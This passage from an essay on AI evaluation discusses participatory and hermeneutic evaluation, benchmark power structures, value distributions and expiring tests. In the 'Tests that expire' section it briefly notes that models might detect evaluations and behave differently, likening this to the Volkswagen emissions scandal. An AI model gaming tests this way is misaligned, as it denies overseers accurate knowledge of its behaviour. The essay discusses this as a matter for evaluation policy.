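The workshops suggest a more careful answer, because people disagreed for different reasons. Some disagreements came from a lack of information. One Pakistani participant had never heard of anyone celebrating the festival of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi, while another described its egg-breaking contests in Skardu. Others were about what pictures are for. Some participants wanted clean streets to counter stereotypes, and others wanted the electricity poles left in. More information wouldn't settle this disagreement, and an average of the two views wouldn't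 describe either one.

Evaluators can try to separate these cases. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, used a one-hour session to clear up misunderstandings about the task. The representatives of each community then judged 40 stories individually and afterwards discussed their agreements and disagreements in focus groups. Judging alone first also reduces the risk that a confident speaker decides everyone's answer. Evaluators could also show judges some of the same stories a month later. Whatever one thinks about interpretation, someone who reverses most of their verdicts and can't explain why is probably unreliable.

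### Computational hermeneutics

Hermeneutics is the study of how people interpret things and how they can justify an interpretation. One of its central ideas is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader of a poem, for example, uses the whole to interpret each line and the lines to interpret the whole, and keeps revising both interpretations. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues apply this tradition to generative AI in *Computational hermeneutics* (2026). They argue that meaning arises only in a context, that several interpretations can be valid at once, and that interpretations naturally conflict. A benchmark with one answer key does not allow for differences in context or for several valid, conflicting interpretations.

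They propose three principles. Evaluation should be iterative, covering a developing exchange and not just one prompt. It should include people, because what matters is often what a person and a system produce together. And it should measure the cultural context as well as the output. They cite research on how human-like chatbots seem, which found that people begin to see a chatbot's behaviour as building a relationship only after several exchanges, so a test with one question per conversation would miss this.

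Suppose that a hospice wants a chatbot to help people write condolence letters, and has to choose between two models. A conventional test might give each model 500 requests and average the raters' scores. An evaluation based on the three principles could work like this:

1. The hospice recruits 12 churchgoers and 12 people with no religion.
2. Each of them uses both models to write to someone they know, and keeps asking for changes until they would send the letter or give up.
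3. They record their decisions and reasons alone, then discuss the letters with people who have recently been bereaved.
4. The hospice changes the chatbot's instructions and its own criteria in response, and runs the evaluation again.

The first round might give these results:

| | Churchgoers who would send the letter | Non-religious people who would send it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 13 of 24 |
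| Model B | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 13 of 24 |

The models are not interchangeable despite their equal totals. Participants point out in the discussion that model A tends to write that the dead person is "in a better place", which comforts many of the churchgoers and annoys most of the others. When users ask it to leave religion out, it does so for one draft and then starts again. The hospice might choose model A if an instruction to ask about religion first solves the problem, which the second round would test.

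The table is an ordinary breakdown by group, so the method still uses numbers. Its added value comes from the reasons, which show the hospice what to change, and from the repeated drafts, which exposed a fault that a single request would have hidden.

Some parts of the letter don't need a discussion group. For example, a program can check whether the model spelled the dead man's name correctly. Kommers and colleagues accept that standard tests work for tasks with a single, well-defined kind of success. They also value ambiguity, which can enrich a poem but would be dangerous in instructions for taking medicine.

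Their claim that AI systems themselves "do" interpretation is weaker. They compare the transformer's attention mechanism, which adjusts the representation of each word based on the others, to the hermeneutic circle. The resemblance is loose, because a reader who revises an interpretation can also give reasons for it. The three principles don't depend on the comparison, since people will interpret a condolence letter regardless of how the model produced it.

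### Cost and automated interpreters

The South Asian workshops took about 148 hours of participants' time (37 people for four hours each). The same exercise with 12 people in each of 50 countries would take 2,400 hours. At $20 an hour, paying participants would cost $48,000, less than twice the cost of GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. A large AI company could easily pay that. Recruiting the right people, translating the discussions and analysing the transcripts would probably cost more, and the results might arrive after the company had replaced the model. Qadri and colleagues agree that thick evaluation is hard to scale, but think this difficulty also shows the limits of scale, because social worlds differ.

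*Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes that language models do some of the interpreting. It starts from the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility. A government can act only on what it can record, and it records people's lives in standard forms that leave out most of the detail. Similarly, a music service records which songs someone plays but not whether they are working or entertaining friends. Until recently only people could write and read thick descriptions, so large organisations relied on numbers. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues think language models could let these organisations use thick descriptions too.

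Their most concrete suggestion is to have a language model do qualitative coding, a common method in the social sciences. A researcher looking for rage in social media posts, for example, might write a paragraph about how angry people use punctuation, then score each post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Every study needs its own coding scheme, and writing one takes expertise. The model would write a scheme for each situation and apply it, and professional coders would check a sample.

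This brings back much of the original problem. The result is again a number, and it supports only a ranking. An organisation with a million posts to sort will use the number and rarely read the paragraph behind it. If a platform promotes posts that score highly for "meaningful connection", people will learn to write posts that score highly. The paper holds that all metrics eventually fail as proxies and that thick description is the alternative, but it gives no reason to think a description would remain reliable once it became a target.

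A single model that interprets everyone's posts would also interpret them all in the same way. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks judged by language models tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure. The paper acknowledges a similar danger, that standardisation could return in a form that is harder to notice. It also warns that a government able to interpret personal data at scale could use this power for surveillance. Checks by human coders would help, but professional coders could miss the same things as the model if none of them belongs to the community concerned.

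A narrower use of automation seems more defensible. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) mentions work in which a model judges images of cultural artefacts using rubrics that researchers based on interviews with community members, so the community chooses the criteria and the model only applies them. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) argues that this choice remains the community's even if a language model can describe an artefact fully. A full description of a wedding dress doesn't settle how the people who wear it want it shown.

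### Comparing one version with the next

If the criteria change after every discussion, nobody can tell whether this year's model is better than last year's. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by having the same people judge several models in one round, as in the hospice example, but that doesn't help them compare those models with one released six months later.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that workshop findings often end up in reports rather than in tests that developers can rerun on later versions. Software engineers have long used regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. The paper suggests recording a community's concerns in the same way. The hospice could keep a dozen conversations in which users asked for no mention of religion, and run them on every new version.

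Such a test can confirm only that the model avoids a known fault, and a developer could train for it like any other benchmark. Finding new faults would still require new discussions. Together, the test and the discussions answer the objection fairly well, as long as nobody treats a pass on the old conversations as proof that the letters are good.

### Who sets the criteria

When evaluators ask people what counts as good, it matters which people they ask. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that a few wealthy institutions now decide this on everyone else's behalf. Kraft and two other colleagues had earlier analysed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Data is expensive, so a developer has little reason to pay for data about other regions if it won't raise the score. The resulting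 model serves people in those regions badly but is still rated accurate on the benchmark.

Researchers outside the large laboratories can publish benchmarks of their own, but they can't make anyone use them. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished five "faces" of oppression, and find four of them in benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to raise scores, and a few companies collect most of the benefit.
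- **Marginalisation:** the contest excludes people who lack computing power, or who work on languages the benchmarks ignore.
- **Powerlessness:** people take part without any say over the terms.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's standards pass for neutral ones.

They call the result an avoidable structural injustice. It doesn't require anyone to intend harm, but some companies have the power to change the system and haven't. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep the partnership secret until the o3 model's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This is a clear conflict of interest, though not evidence that o3's score was false.

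The argument about incentives is plausible but incomplete. Companies may neglect a language because they have few paying customers who speak it, and a fairer benchmark would not change that. Shared contests have also helped outsiders challenge famous laboratories. Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from Bean and colleagues' review that missing evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless", since the reviewers didn't check whether the benchmarks work.

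Branford and Kraft would like evaluation to come closer to what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls well-ordered science, in which a conversation among all points of view guides the choice of questions. They think sites where the public votes on chatbots don't meet this standard, because voters can choose between answers but can't change what they are asked, and companies use the votes to improve their own products. They want communities to run evaluations themselves and keep the benefits. They also accept that science needs some shared standards.

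Communities have powerful members too. One of the Pakistani participants remarked that ambassadors and officials would want the best possible images of the country, while "we want to have stray cats". *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes a method in which a community organisation appoints someone to work out with its members how they want to appear. If the organisation is a tourist board, the preferences it records will probably leave out details like the stray cats.

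Supporters of participation can reply that every benchmark relies on somebody's judgment, usually that of researchers and hired annotators, and that most benchmarks don't make this obvious. This is a good reason to report who took part, but not to assume that a community's representatives speak for all its members. Evaluators could consult several organisations that are likely to disagree, and publish minority opinions beside the main result.

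### Values as distributions

In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson tries to avoid choosing whose values are right. She thinks evaluators should first describe which values a model expresses, and report a distribution instead of one verdict. Her World Values Benchmark compares the probabilities a model gives to different answers with the answers people in many countries gave to the World Values Survey, which asks about their beliefs.

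A common measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. D is 0 if the two match exactly. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. In a country where half the people say yes, D is 0.02, and in a country where 90% do, it is 0.23. The majority says yes in the second country and so, usually, does the model, but its answers are much closer to those of the divided country.

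On a question about not wanting homosexual neighbours, the answers of the model Johnson tested were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. A Dutch company would want to know this before using the model. But the distance alone doesn't show a fault in the model, because matching a population's prejudices may not be desirable. The company still has to decide how the model should answer. National figures can also hide the regional differences that mattered so much in the workshops.

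The wording of a question can change the result. When Johnson asked LaMDA, an earlier Google model, about family, its answers differed depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Her benchmark therefore averages over several wordings. She also draws a philosophical conclusion, participatory realism, which she takes from debates about quantum physics. On this view, the prompt helps create the answer rather than retrieving one that already exists inside the model.

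The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the model has no opinion about family independent of the wording. The model may still have a stable tendency to answer each wording in a particular way, and evaluators can measure this tendency like any other property. Johnson allows for something similar when she describes the trained weights as a hidden structure that guides the output. Her benchmark is useful even to someone who rejects the philosophy, and it shows that evaluators can measure models without assuming there is one right answer.

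### Tests that expire

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) considers what regulators should do if every test eventually stops working. It proposes overseeing the tests themselves, so that someone regularly checks whether a measure still tracks what it was supposed to track. The usual response is to write a harder test, which eventually stops working too.

The article compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. AI developers could do the same, and there is evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The article exaggerates when it describes models as adapting during a test, since a benchmark run doesn't normally change a model's parameters. The adaptation usually comes later, when developers use the results to train the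 next version.

Their proposal has three main parts. Regulators should specify who reviews a system and what would count as harm, as well as the score it has to reach. They should use several measures that limit one another. They should also study how measures fail, because a sudden rise in scores, or a growing gap between scores and real-world results, may reveal how companies are responding to the rules. Each major test would have a sunset clause, which ends its official use unless a review finds that it still works. Evaluators with different incentives would check one another's conclusions.

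Parts of this already exist. Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, makers of AI medical devices submit a plan describing future changes and how they will validate them. But a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release is still much less developed than testing before it. Without such monitoring, nobody can tell whether success on the earlier tests predicted how well a system works in use.

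The claim that all measures decay under enough pressure is too strong, given how well ImageNet's rankings held up. A fixed expiry date could also end a useful series of results, or give companies a regular chance to lobby for an easier test. Making renewal depend on evidence reduces the risk of losing a useful series, but not the risk of lobbying. Consulting affected communities, which Gasser and colleagues also recommend, might reduce the risk of lobbying, because the review would then include people with different interests.

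The proposal also raises the question of who will check the reviewers. They don't need to be infallible, as long as they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the original test. When NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990, its main mirror was the wrong shape by about two thousandths of a millimetre. The contractor had tested the mirror, but with badly calibrated instruments and no effective independent check. Even a less precise second test would have been valuable if it didn't share the first one's fault. Gasser and colleagues admit that no institution in AI governance can yet work this way. To build one, governments would have to fund an evaluator that regularly announces that its own tests no longer work.
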